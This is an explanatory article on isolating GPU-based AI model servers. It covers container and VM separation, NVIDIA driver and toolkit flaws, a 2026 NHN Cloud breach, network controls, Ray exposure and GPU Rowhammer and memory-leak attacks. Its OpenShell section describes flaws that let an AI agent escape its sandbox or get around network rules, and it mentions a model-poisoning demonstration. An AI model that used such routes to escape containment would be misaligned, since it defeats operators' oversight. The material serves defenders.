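NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits a large GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own compute units and memory, so one user can't fill a neighbour's memory. On the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, the partitions use 98 of the 108 compute units and leave about 9% of them idle. Containers on separate partitions still share the same driver. Virtual machines that share a GPU depend on NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager instead. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes another flaw in that manager, CVE-2025-33220, which could let a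 malicious virtual machine escape and compromise the hypervisor.

A dedicated machine shares no kernel, driver or GPU with other customers. It still shares the network, storage and management systems, and it may have firmware that a previous customer tampered with. The model runs at full speed, but at $2 per GPU-hour, a hospital that needs one GPU and rents a machine with eight pays $336 a day for the seven idle ones.

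| Method | What users still share | What it stops | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Kernel, GPU driver | A hijacked program reading its neighbours' files | Close to none |
| Container with gVisor | GPU driver, a small part of the kernel | Many kernel flaws and some driver flaws | System calls 2.2 times as long, GPU work about the same |
| Small virtual machine with its own GPU | Hypervisor, server firmware | Kernel and driver flaws | 0 to 2% of GPU speed |
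| GPU partitions with containers | Kernel, GPU driver, the chip | One user taking another's GPU memory or computing time | About 9% of an A100's compute units |
| Dedicated machine | Network, storage, management systems | Flaws that need a neighbour on the same machine | None |

Operators can combine these methods. A provider that runs strangers' programs should use at least a virtual machine for each customer, because a small loss of speed is better than a driver flaw that exposes every customer. Containers are reasonable for one team running its own code. The hospital's forty researchers are somewhere between these two cases. If their machine has eight GPUs that can each be split seven ways, it has 56 partitions, enough for everyone whose model fits in a seventh of a GPU. The partitions would keep the researchers' work from interfering with each other's, but one hostile download could still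 attack the shared driver, so the hospital would have to patch it promptly.

### How GPU software weakens containers

A model in a container can use a GPU only if the container lets it call the part of the driver that runs in the kernel. According to the security company Quarkslab, this part accepts commands through device files, and programs without special privileges can send most of these commands. NVIDIA intended the commands for its own libraries, but the driver accepts them from other programs too. Quarkslab's researchers used two bugs in this part of the driver to read and write the kernel's memory from an ordinary program, which is generally enough to break out of a container.

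The NVIDIA Container Toolkit creates another opening for attackers. A container's driver files must match the driver on the host machine, so the toolkit adds them as the container starts. It uses hooks, which are small helper programs that run on the host with high privileges.

CVE-2025-23266, which the cloud security company Wiz named NVIDIAScape, was a flaw in some of these hooks. NVIDIA's advisory says an attacker could run code with elevated permissions, according to The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025). One of the hooks accepted settings from the container image, so a customer who supplied a malicious image could control a privileged program outside the container, then take over the host and every other container on it.

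The flaw scored 9.0, but an operator's risk depends on who supplies the images. A laboratory that builds all its own images would be at risk only if someone tampered with one. Customers of a managed AI service routinely upload images, so any of them could have attempted the attack. A filter around the container does little to restrict a helper that runs outside it. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine would have contained the damage if the toolkit ran inside that machine.

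BeyondMachines listed the fixed versions as 1.17.8 of the toolkit and 25.3.1 of GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster, and reported no known attacks at the time. Operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could disable the affected hook. The hook helps newer CUDA versions run on older drivers, so disabling it was a problem only for operators who needed that compatibility because they had put off a driver update.

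### The NHN Cloud breach

NHN Cloud runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The centre opened in October 2023 and runs AI workloads for about 200 institutions and businesses. On 6 December 2026 the company announced that an intruder had broken in and installed malware.

An attacker exploited a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to enter an internal container at NHN Cloud, then compromised a hypervisor, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达GPU驱动漏洞成突破口 韩国云厂商称数据中心遭网络攻击* (2026). NHN Cloud found signs that some customers' virtual machines on that hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses. The company had not initially confirmed any leak of personal data.

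Two days later NHN Payco, a digital payment company in the same group, announced a leak affecting about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants (The Korea Times, *Personal info of some 5.7 mil. digital wallet service users breached*, 2026). Payco didn't name the provider whose infrastructure the attacker had entered, but NHN Cloud attributes the leak to the Gwangju intrusion, which it says spread to its data centre in Pangyo (차, *NHN클라우드 해킹에…고객사 ‘연쇄 경고등’*, 2026).

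| Korean time | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 November, about 5:25 | First known intrusion attempt |
| 5 December, about 14:00 to 18:00 | Personal data leaves Payco's systems |
| 5 December | NHN Cloud confirms the breach |
| 6 December | NHN Cloud publishes its notice, and Payco discovers the leak at about 16:00 |
| 7 December, 9:00 | NHN Cloud restores access to its API in all regions |
| 8 December | Payco announces the leak |

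The Payco times come from the company's notice, as reported by 김 (2026) in *NHN클라우드 해킹에 간편결제 '페이코'도 털렸다, 악성 프로그램 공격에 570만 명 개인정보 유출*. More than six days passed between the first attempt and the theft. NHN Cloud confirmed the breach on the day of the theft, but it isn't clear whether that was before or after the data was stolen.

Some important parts of the story are still missing.

| Question | What the companies have reported | What remains unknown |
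|---|---|---|
| How did the attacker get in? | Through a GPU driver flaw and a container | The CVE number, the driver version, and how the attacker first ran code on a GPU machine |
| How did the intrusion spread? | To some hypervisors in Gwangju, then to Pangyo | The route from container to hypervisor, and from one data centre to the other |
| What did the attacker take? | Data on about 6 million Payco users and merchants | Whether other customers lost data |
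| Who was it? | Two outside addresses linked to the attack | The attacker's identity, and whether they used ARTEX, an AI tool for penetration tests, as some have suggested |

Even the step from container to hypervisor is uncertain. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* compares two early accounts. According to one, NHN Cloud hadn't explained how the attacker made that move. The other noted that its source didn't confirm the attacker had crossed an isolation boundary at all. A driver flaw is a plausible route, but the attacker could also have used a stolen password.

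ThreatRoundup lists five high-severity driver flaws from NVIDIA's September updates as candidates, but no public evidence connects them to the attack. If the attacker used one of them, the patch had been available for 60 days when the intrusion began. If the attacker used a flaw unknown to NVIDIA, no patch existed and only isolation could have limited the damage. NHN Cloud says it has since applied patches but hasn't named them, so nobody outside the company can tell whether faster patching would have prevented the breach.

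NHN Cloud blocked the two outside addresses, isolated the machines that the attacker had used as relays, revoked credentials it believed had leaked and switched off the API of a compromised management tool. That tool may explain the spread better than the driver flaw does. Management tools can often control machines at several sites, so the attacker could have used one to move from Gwangju to Pangyo. This is a guess, because the company has not published the route.

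Payco's encryption limited the harm. The stolen names, phone numbers and account numbers were encrypted, and Payco says the attacker didn't get the keys. Birth dates, nationalities and some users' employers were not encrypted. Storing decryption keys separately from the data gives an operator protection that doesn't depend on the hypervisor.

Korean journalists have also asked whether NHN Cloud spent too little on security. 차 reports that the company's security spending fell from 4.5% of revenue in 2023 to 3.01% in 2025, while its security staff shrank from 38.8 to 37.8 people. But revenue grew by more than half, so spending in won rose slightly, from about 6.4 billion to 6.5 billion. NHN Cloud's latest share is also higher than those of its main domestic rivals, Naver Cloud (2.61%) and KT Cloud (1.66%). Security seems not to have kept pace with the company's growth, but these figures are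 weak evidence for the cause of this breach.

### Choosing which connections to allow

Network isolation starts with a firewall that blocks everything except listed connections. The list for the hospital's chatbot could be quite short.

| From | To | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The internet | Web gateway | Yes, with a user login |
| Web gateway | Inference server | Yes, with the gateway's own credentials |
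| Monitoring server | GPU monitoring port | Yes |
| Administrators' entry machine | Management controllers | Yes, with a second login step |
| Inference server | Management controllers | No |
| Inference server | The internet | No |

With these rules, an outsider has to get through the gateway before they can try to exploit a flaw in vLLM. An intruder who takes over vLLM can't send data directly out of the network or reach the server's hardware controllers.

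### Keeping serving and monitoring ports off the internet

A port is a numbered entrance through which a program accepts network connections. Operators tend to remember the port that serves the model but forget the ones that other tools open.

DCGM Exporter is an NVIDIA tool that publishes each GPU's temperature, memory use and errors for a monitoring system to collect. Between March and May 2026, researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed these readings to the internet without requiring a login (Markovic, 2026, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*). The readings covered over 12,000 GPUs, which belonged to nearly 300 organisations and had an estimated value of $100 million.

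The readings would help an attacker choose a target, because they give the exact model of each GPU and how heavily it is used. About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages through which a stranger could crash the exporter, leaving the operator without warnings about GPU faults. NVIDIA gave this flaw, CVE-2026-47483, a severity score of 8.2 and published a bulletin on 28 July. That score seems high for an operator whose monitoring port is closed to outsiders, and it doesn't mean an attacker could take control of the model.

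Lava's researchers first assumed that operators had exposed the debugging pages by mistake. Then they found the same pages in NVIDIA's official, unmodified container. An operator who installed the tool exactly as supplied could therefore have exposed the pages too, if the port was open to the internet.

Customers who rent from a cloud provider still have to restrict network access themselves. Voltage Park, the provider with the largest group of exposed hosts, confirmed that customers had set up all 71 of the exposed DCGM Exporters on its infrastructure. The fix is to let only the monitoring server connect to the exporter, usually on port 9400, and to restrict every other tool on the machine in the same way.

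### Requiring a login between internal services

Outsiders can sometimes reach internal services, which operators often leave without a login because they assume outsiders can't reach them. In August 2026 NVIDIA patched a flaw that allowed this, CVE-2026-65105, in NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents. Researchers had used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program that serves models, and make lasting changes to a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

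Attackers can use DNS rebinding to reach a service that a firewall hides from the internet. The attacker first points a web address at their own server, then changes it to point to a machine on the victim's network. A browser that still trusts the address can then deliver the attacker's requests to the service. A login on the model server should stop most such requests, because the attacker's page doesn't have the password.

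Mutual TLS is a common way for programs to log in to each other. Each service has a certificate, a signed file that proves its identity, and both sides check each other's certificates before they exchange data. The inference server can then accept requests from the gateway and refuse them from a hijacked monitoring tool. Mutual TLS also encrypts the traffic, so someone who taps the network can't read patients' letters. The drawback is that an expired certificate can stop the service, so someone has to automate renewals.

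### Putting management on its own network

Management software can reinstall or restart every machine, so a flaw in it can bypass all the methods in the first table, including dedicated machines. NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller automates the setup and maintenance of bare-metal servers, which customers use without a hypervisor. On 22 September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 14 flaws in versions up to 1.9, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026).

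The most severe flaw, CVE-2026-65113, scored 9.8 and involved login details written into the program's code. Such details are usually the same in every installation, and an operator can't fix the problem by choosing a better password. CVE-2026-65114 was an important function that required no login. Version 2.0 fixed all 14 flaws. Until operators installed it, their best protection was to keep the software on a network attackers couldn't reach.

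A management network connects the controllers, switches and administration tools, and has no direct link to the network that carries users' requests. Administrators enter it through one closely monitored machine that requires a second login step, such as a hardware key. Firewall rules inside the network also block connections between management controllers, which do not need to contact each other, so that an intruder cannot use one to command the rest.

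This separation takes effort and can lock administrators out during an emergency, so they need a tested backup route. It also fails if someone connects an ordinary laptop to both networks for convenience.

### Limiting outgoing traffic

Most model servers answer incoming requests and rarely need to start a connection to the internet. Blocking outbound connections stops an intruder from downloading more tools or sending stolen data directly to an outside server. KBY Technologies recommends allowing only the connections each workload needs, and warns that a rule blocking everything can also block DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. The operator can allow lookups through an internal DNS server and should log them, because attackers can hide small amounts of data in the names they look up.

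Limiting where a server can send data works better than an alarm for large transfers. Suppose each of Payco's 6 million records took up 2 kilobytes. Sending all 12 gigabytes over four hours would take about 0.8 megabytes a second, too little to stand out on a busy server. A rule that allowed connections only to known machines would have blocked the transfer at any speed.

A speed limit is more useful for protecting model weights, because the files are large. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Copying it would take about two days at 0.8 megabytes a second, which gives the operator time to notice.

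NHN Cloud asked customers to search their logs for the two addresses linked to its breach. A match is a reason to investigate, but KBY Technologies points out that a customer who finds none may still have been affected, because the attacker may have used other addresses. An operator that already has a list of permitted destinations can look for connections to any other destination without knowing the attacker's addresses.

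### Using credentials that expire

An intruder on a model server will look for passwords and keys that work elsewhere. Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen copy is useful. A key stolen at a random time keeps working for half its lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and 30 minutes for a one-hour key.

In a case like NHN Cloud's, a one-hour key stolen on 29 November would have expired before the theft on 5 December. But an intruder who still controlled the server could keep requesting new keys, just as the real service does. Short lifetimes therefore work best when each key also has narrow permissions. For example, the chatbot's key might only allow it to read one model folder, so renewing the key would give the intruder no further access.

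### Ray and the developers who left isolation to operators

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines, and companies use it to train and serve models. For years, anyone who could reach its job interface could run a program on the cluster without logging in. Researchers reported this in 2023 as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a vulnerability, arguing that Ray exists to run the code people give it and that operators should keep it on a trusted network.

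Attackers have found many Ray clusters exposed to the internet. In *ShadowRay* (2024), the security company Oligo described a campaign, under way since September 2023, in which attackers had compromised hundreds of clusters, mined cryptocurrency on them and found database passwords and keys for other services. In November 2025 Oligo reported another campaign, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used Ray's own features to spread their malware. By then Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, compared with thousands in its earlier report.

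Anyscale had a reasonable case for relying on a closed network instead of a login. A login wouldn't make it safe to give a stranger an account, because every user can run any program. A closed network also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. Operators of many databases and internal tools accept the same arrangement.

Oligo, however, argued that the dispute itself made operators less safe because some scanners omit disputed flaws, so a scan could come back clean even when the cluster was open. Operators could also expose the interface to other machines by following some deployment guides. Even a trusted network can sometimes be reached from outside. For example, another Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, could let a malicious web page attack Ray on a developer's own computer through the browser.

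Anyscale was right that operators need network isolation, but the evidence favours critics who said it wasn't enough. Hundreds of thousands of servers were exposed, which suggests that a warning in the documentation didn't work, even if some were decoys or test machines. Operators had no patch for CVE-2023-48022 and had to rely on a firewall until November 2025, when Ray 2.52 added an optional login, two years after the original disclosure. They still need a firewall because the login was off by default when it first appeared.

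### Patching the isolation software

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents, restricts which files an agent can open, which programs it can run and which machines it can contact. On 25 August 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 18 flaws in OpenShell and NemoClaw, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026). Three of the OpenShell flaws affected its restrictions on agents.

| CVE number | What failed | Severity |
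|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-65093 | An attacker could escape from the sandbox | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-65083 | The interface that creates sandboxes accepted inputs it should have refused | 9.9 |
| CVE-2026-65092 | A specially written web path could get around the network rules on Linux | High |

An operator might reasonably have given an agent riskier work, relying on OpenShell to contain it. Any operator who did so and then delayed the August update was depending on a sandbox with a published bypass. Sandboxes, hypervisors and firewalls therefore belong in the component inventory, with update deadlines at least as short as those for the programs they contain.

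Operators can also avoid depending on one product for every restriction. If OpenShell is the only thing blocking an agent's outgoing traffic, CVE-2026-65092 might let the agent contact a service the operator meant to forbid. A firewall on a separate machine would still block connections to unapproved servers, even if the agent had escaped from the sandbox. It might not stop a forbidden request to an approved server, because many firewalls check only the destination, not the path within the site. The approved server therefore needs its own login and permissions, so the agent's key doesn't work for the forbidden request.

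## Attacks on the hardware and encrypted execution

Firewalls, hypervisors and sandboxes rely on the chips to keep each program's data separate and unchanged. GPUs sometimes fail to do this. They can leave one user's data in memory for the next user to read, let a program alter data it has no permission to change, or reveal through timing what another user is doing. Someone with physical access to a server can also tap its memory directly.

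### Data left in GPU memory

GPU programs store temporary results in small blocks of very fast memory beside the processing units. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, found that some GPUs didn't clear these blocks between programs, so an ordinary user on the same machine could read what the previous program had left there.

AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 blocks of memory of 64 KB each, about 5.5 MB in total. A language model with 33 layers reuses that memory for each layer, so it leaked about 181 MB per query. From this data, the researchers could work out which public model the victim was running and reconstruct its answers, with a few words missing, repeated or wrong. They made the demonstration easier by replacing one routine in llama.cpp, the program running the model, with their own version. They believe a more complex attack would work without that change.

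The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the leak in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google also found it in some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA's GPUs, which most AI servers use, were not affected, possibly because earlier researchers had found similar leaks in them. By February 2024, Qualcomm and Imagination had released fixes, Apple had fixed its newer chips, and AMD was still investigating.

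To prevent the leak, the GPU must clear the memory before any other program can run. AMD's open-source driver cleared it in a separate task, so an attacker's program could run just before that task. An operator buying GPUs from a less common supplier can use the researchers' public test program to check for the leak. If a GPU fails the test, people who don't trust one another shouldn't share it.

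### Flipping bits by reading memory quickly

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. If a program reads one row thousands of times within a few milliseconds, the neighbouring rows can lose charge, which may change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. An attacker with permission to read only their own row can use it to corrupt data in someone else's.

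Rowhammer attacks on ordinary computer memory are more than a decade old. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated the first one on a separate graphics card. They flipped eight bits in an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out, after spending 30 hours on each of four memory banks. The same method flipped none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

Eight bits out of the billions in a model may seem harmless, but the effect depends on which bits they are. A common 16-bit format for model weights uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. For ordinary positive numbers, the value is

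value = 2^(exponent − 15) × (1 + fraction ÷ 1,024)

| | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 01110 (14) | 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 01110 (14) | 0000000001 | 0.5005 |
| Highest exponent bit flipped | 11110 (30) | 0000000000 | 32,768 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536.

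Each unit in a model multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If a unit has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and every weight is between −0.5 and 0.5, the sum is between −500 and 500. If one weight becomes 32,768, the sum is at least 32,268, wherever in that range the other 999 weights fall. Later layers combine this huge number with their other inputs, so the final answer may depend very little on what the user sent. The effect would be worse if the changed weight's input were 2, because the product, 65,536, would exceed the largest number the format can hold (65,504).

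In the GPUHammer tests, a single bit flip in one weight cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.02%. That was the worst result of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but about eight attempts were generally enough to destroy the accuracy of any of the five models tested. The researchers tried four of the eight bit flips they had found. Two hit the highest exponent bit and did this kind of damage, while the other two hit the fraction bits and changed almost nothing. All five models were image classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models, although those use the same kind of arithmetic.

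Checking the model file at startup won't catch this attack, because it leaves the file on disk intact and changes the weight later, in GPU memory. Regular test requests with known answers would reveal a drop in accuracy this large, and reloading the weights would undo it, but neither would prevent another attack.

### What error-correcting memory costs and what it stops

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that the hardware uses to repair small errors. On the A6000, it can correct one wrong bit in each group of 16 bytes and detect two, but three can escape detection. Turning it on used 6.5% of the memory, about 3 GB of the card's 48 GB, and slowed machine learning programs by 3 to 10%. It would have repaired every bit flip that GPUHammer caused, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence.

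By early 2026, attackers could use flipped bits to take control of a whole server as well as damage a model. *GPUBreach* (2026) did this by altering the GPU's page tables, which record the memory each program may use. A program that can change these tables can give itself access to other programs' data and, from there, take over the server. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes GPUBreach and two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. Error correction still stopped all three, because the flipped bits were too far apart to defeat it.

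In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then greatly increased the number of flips. They compared their results with the published results for the earlier attacks, all measured with error correction off.

| Attack | GPU | Flipped bits per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
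| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

There were so many flips that some fell close together. The researchers found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three flips.

They then turned on error correction on an A6000 and attacked four of its memory banks. This caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one that it wrongly treated as repaired. Each of the 94 stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset the GPU. An attacker could cause about one such crash an hour, and if each reset took 18 minutes, the server would be down for roughly 5.5 hours a day. After nine crashes in one bank in less than 18 hours, NVIDIA's software marked the GPU as eligible for replacement.

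The attack could also take over the server. The GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, which made 26 of the 94 detected errors usable, but only if the server's IOMMU (the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach) was off. The single undetected error gave the researchers full control even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable errors took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

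NVIDIA has since changed its advice and, according to OSG (2026), now recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, and choosing data-centre GPUs where security matters most. NVIDIA says the IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the takeover. "Substantially limit" is more accurate, since the IOMMU would have blocked 26 of the 27 usable errors. GPUThor has no CVE number, so an operator that tracks only CVE numbers would miss it. A driver update alone doesn't fix it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave 15 November 2026 as the date for publishing the attack code.

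GPUThor flipped no bits on several other GPUs, including the A10, A30, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that they are immune, because the first results on the A6000 understated the problem about 7,000-fold. The two teams also didn't test the H100 or B200, which many large AI services use.

The hospital's forty researchers are in a fairly good position if their shared machine has A100s, because GPUHammer flipped no bits on that model and separate GPU partitions keep different users' data out of the same memory bank. A provider that rents shared A5000s to strangers has a more urgent problem. It should turn on error correction and the IOMMU, stop putting unrelated customers on one card, and move untrusted programs to other GPUs when it can. Customers should ask about these settings too, because the cloud service that rented Lin and colleagues three of their GPUs didn't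 let them turn on error correction.

### Secrets revealed by timing and shared hardware

The GPUThor tests include a simple timing side-channel attack. NVIDIA's hardware doesn't report which bit it has corrected, but a test program took 7.6 milliseconds when a correction occurred and 4.5 when none did, so the researchers could detect corrections from the running time. They also cite earlier side-channel attacks that recovered screen contents and model parameters from GPUs.

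Language model services can leak information in a similar way. An inference server may save its work on the opening of each prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins with the same words. A stranger who guesses how a patient's letter begins might then learn from a faster reply that the guess was right. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, but the server then has to repeat some work.

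Not sharing a GPU is the most reliable defence against attacks that depend on shared GPU hardware. Restricting precise timers also helps, but operators use those timers to find out why a model is slow. Most operators should probably deal with driver flaws first, because an attacker who can run a program next to the victim's may find a driver flaw easier to exploit than a timing difference.

### How confidential computing works

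A hospital that rents a server normally has to trust everyone who controls the server's hypervisor, which could include an intruder. Confidential computing is meant to remove most of that need for trust by running programs in memory that the chip encrypts or isolates, so that the host's owner and software can't read it.

Encrypted execution begins with the main processor, which creates a virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The hypervisor can still start and stop the virtual machine, but it gets only scrambled data if it reads the memory.

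The GPU then starts in a confidential mode that blocks the host from accessing its memory. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys and encrypt the weights, prompts and commands that pass between them. If the model uses several GPUs, the links between them are encrypted too.

So far, the hospital has only the provider's word that any of this is switched on. Attestation provides evidence through signed statements from the chips about their hardware, firmware and software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how this works for NVIDIA GPUs. Each GPU combines a unique secret, set at the factory, with measurements of its firmware to produce a signing key. A measurement is a kind of checksum, so it changes if the firmware is altered. The checking program verifies a chain of five certificates leading back to NVIDIA, checks with NVIDIA whether any have been revoked, and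 examines the GPU's signed report on its firmware and driver. The main processor signs a similar report about the virtual machine.

The hospital should release the model's decryption key only after checking both reports. Until then, the weights stay encrypted on the provider's disk. The hospital keeps the key on a separate server it controls. The server compares the reports with a list of approved versions and, if they match, sends the key in a form that only that virtual machine can open. If someone has changed the software or turned off the GPU's protection, the reports shouldn't match and the weights stay encrypted. The list can also exclude firmware versions with known flaws.

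### How much it slows a model down

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the performance of the same server with confidential computing on and off. The server had eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs and used Intel TDX.

| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
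| Answering requests on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |
| Answering requests on one GPU, with SGLang as supplied | About 35 to 39% |

The delay comes from communicating with the GPU, which calculates as fast as before. Sending it one command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 with the protection on. Generating one word may take hundreds of commands. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, sending them one at a time made each step 2.41 times as long. Recording the sequence and sending it as a single command cut the penalty to 4%.

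Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange results over encrypted links. Memory is barely affected, with a fixed 700 MB reserved on a GPU that has 183 GB available.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from reports of small slowdowns. They report both good and bad results, and say that NVIDIA found similarly small slowdowns. But they didn't measure startup time, attestation or traffic between servers, so an operator with a model spread over several machines needs its own tests. An operator that simply turns the feature on may see a slowdown closer to 35% than to 1%.

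### The physical attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. The board can observe or interfere with traffic between the processor and its memory. All three attacks exploited the fact that, under the same key, the processor always encrypts the same value at the same address to the same result. A hidden value that can only be "yes" or "no" therefore has only two encrypted forms at a given address. An attacker who learns which is which can read the value from then on without the key.

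| Attack | Equipment | Systems affected | What it exposed | Shown against GPU attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Interposer that only listens, under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestations | No |
| Battering RAM | Interposer that redirects memory addresses, about $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Protected memory, which the attacker could also alter | No |
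| TEE.fail | Interposer that only listens, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine | Yes |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, and DDR5 is the successor to DDR4 memory. All three attacks require someone to open the server and install the device.

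WireTap's equipment can come from second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the attack produced a signing key within 45 minutes. The Battering RAM device, which researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium helped develop, costs less than 50 euros, according to the university. It behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the startup checks, and begins redirecting addresses later, according to The Hacker News (2025).

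TEE.fail matters most for AI because it reached newer servers and GPU attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier researchers had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. The team built its own version with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron, and used it to extract a key from an Intel server that passed every check as genuine and up to date. With that key, it could sign false reports for programs running without protection.

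The attackers presented a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, so they didn't have to break the GPU's key. The false Intel report made the combination look legitimate. The attack worked on several applications, including a web interface for a language model, where users could have seen a valid attestation while the server's owner read every message.

### When the manufacturers' reply is good enough

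AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms the result but offers no fix, because AMD doesn't design SEV-SNP to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise treats physical attacks as out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory, so a fix would need new hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for such a fix unrealistic, partly because Intel dropped an earlier design that resisted these attacks, in part for performance reasons.

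The reply is good enough for a hospital that rents from a large, well-guarded data centre and mainly fears remote intruders. An attacker who took over the hypervisor, as reportedly happened at NHN Cloud, would find it much harder to read the memory of a confidential virtual machine, but could still switch the machine off or log in to it with stolen passwords. To install an interposer, an attacker would have to get past the guards, open the right server and leave unnoticed.

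Confidential computing is not enough for an operator that distrusts the provider itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that the company hosting the hardware usually runs the hypervisor too. Customers who use confidential computing to avoid trusting that company's software must therefore still trust the company not to tamper with the servers. That may be reasonable, since one dishonest administrator can copy memory from a desk more easily than a whole company can hide soldering work in its data centre. But customers are then relying on the company's conduct, with no technical guarantee against tampering.

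The reply is weakest when strangers or customers own the machines. Some blockchain networks accept any computer that passes attestation, wherever it is. A developer that installs valuable weights on a customer's servers has a similar problem, because the customer can work on the hardware in private for weeks. Spending $1,000 on equipment is unlikely to deter someone trying to steal weights worth millions. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a server is in a secure location, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. A developer that can do neither shouldn't rely on confidential computing to keep the weights secret.

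The reply also doesn't cover attacks that need no physical access, which guards and locked doors can't stop. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The attack took control of the small security processor inside the chip and extracted the secret seed behind the chip's attestation key. With the seed, an attacker could sign a report listing newer firmware than the chip is running. A cautious operator can ask the provider for a different processor generation and have its key server refuse Milan processors.

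### Flaws inside the protected program

Confidential computing protects a program from the rest of the machine but doesn't fix flaws in the program. A hospital that ran vLLM 0.14.0 with video enabled inside a confidential virtual machine would still have been vulnerable to the malicious video of February 2026. The attacker's code would have run inside the protected memory, where it could have read the patients' letters. Attestation would have passed, because it measures the software at startup and the hospital had approved that version. The provider's security tools would have been less likely to detect the attack, because they can't read the protected memory.

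The hospital can at least use the key server to enforce its patching. Once the fixed version is ready, the hospital removes 0.14.0 from the approved list, and any old copy started after that can't get the key to the weights. Copies already running have the key in memory, so the hospital also has to shut them down.

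## Testing whether the protections hold

After the hospital takes an old version of vLLM off its approved list, it still has to find out whether a copy is running somewhere. It also has to check its other protections, because a firewall rule can contain a typing error and an administrator can miss a machine. The most direct check is a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A few testers can't try everything on a large network in a week, so cheaper checks have to cover the rest.

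### Written permission and limits

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, so the operator should put its permission in writing before a test begins. The operator can authorize tests only on systems it controls. A hospital that rents its servers also needs the provider's agreement before anyone attacks the hypervisor, because other customers depend on it.

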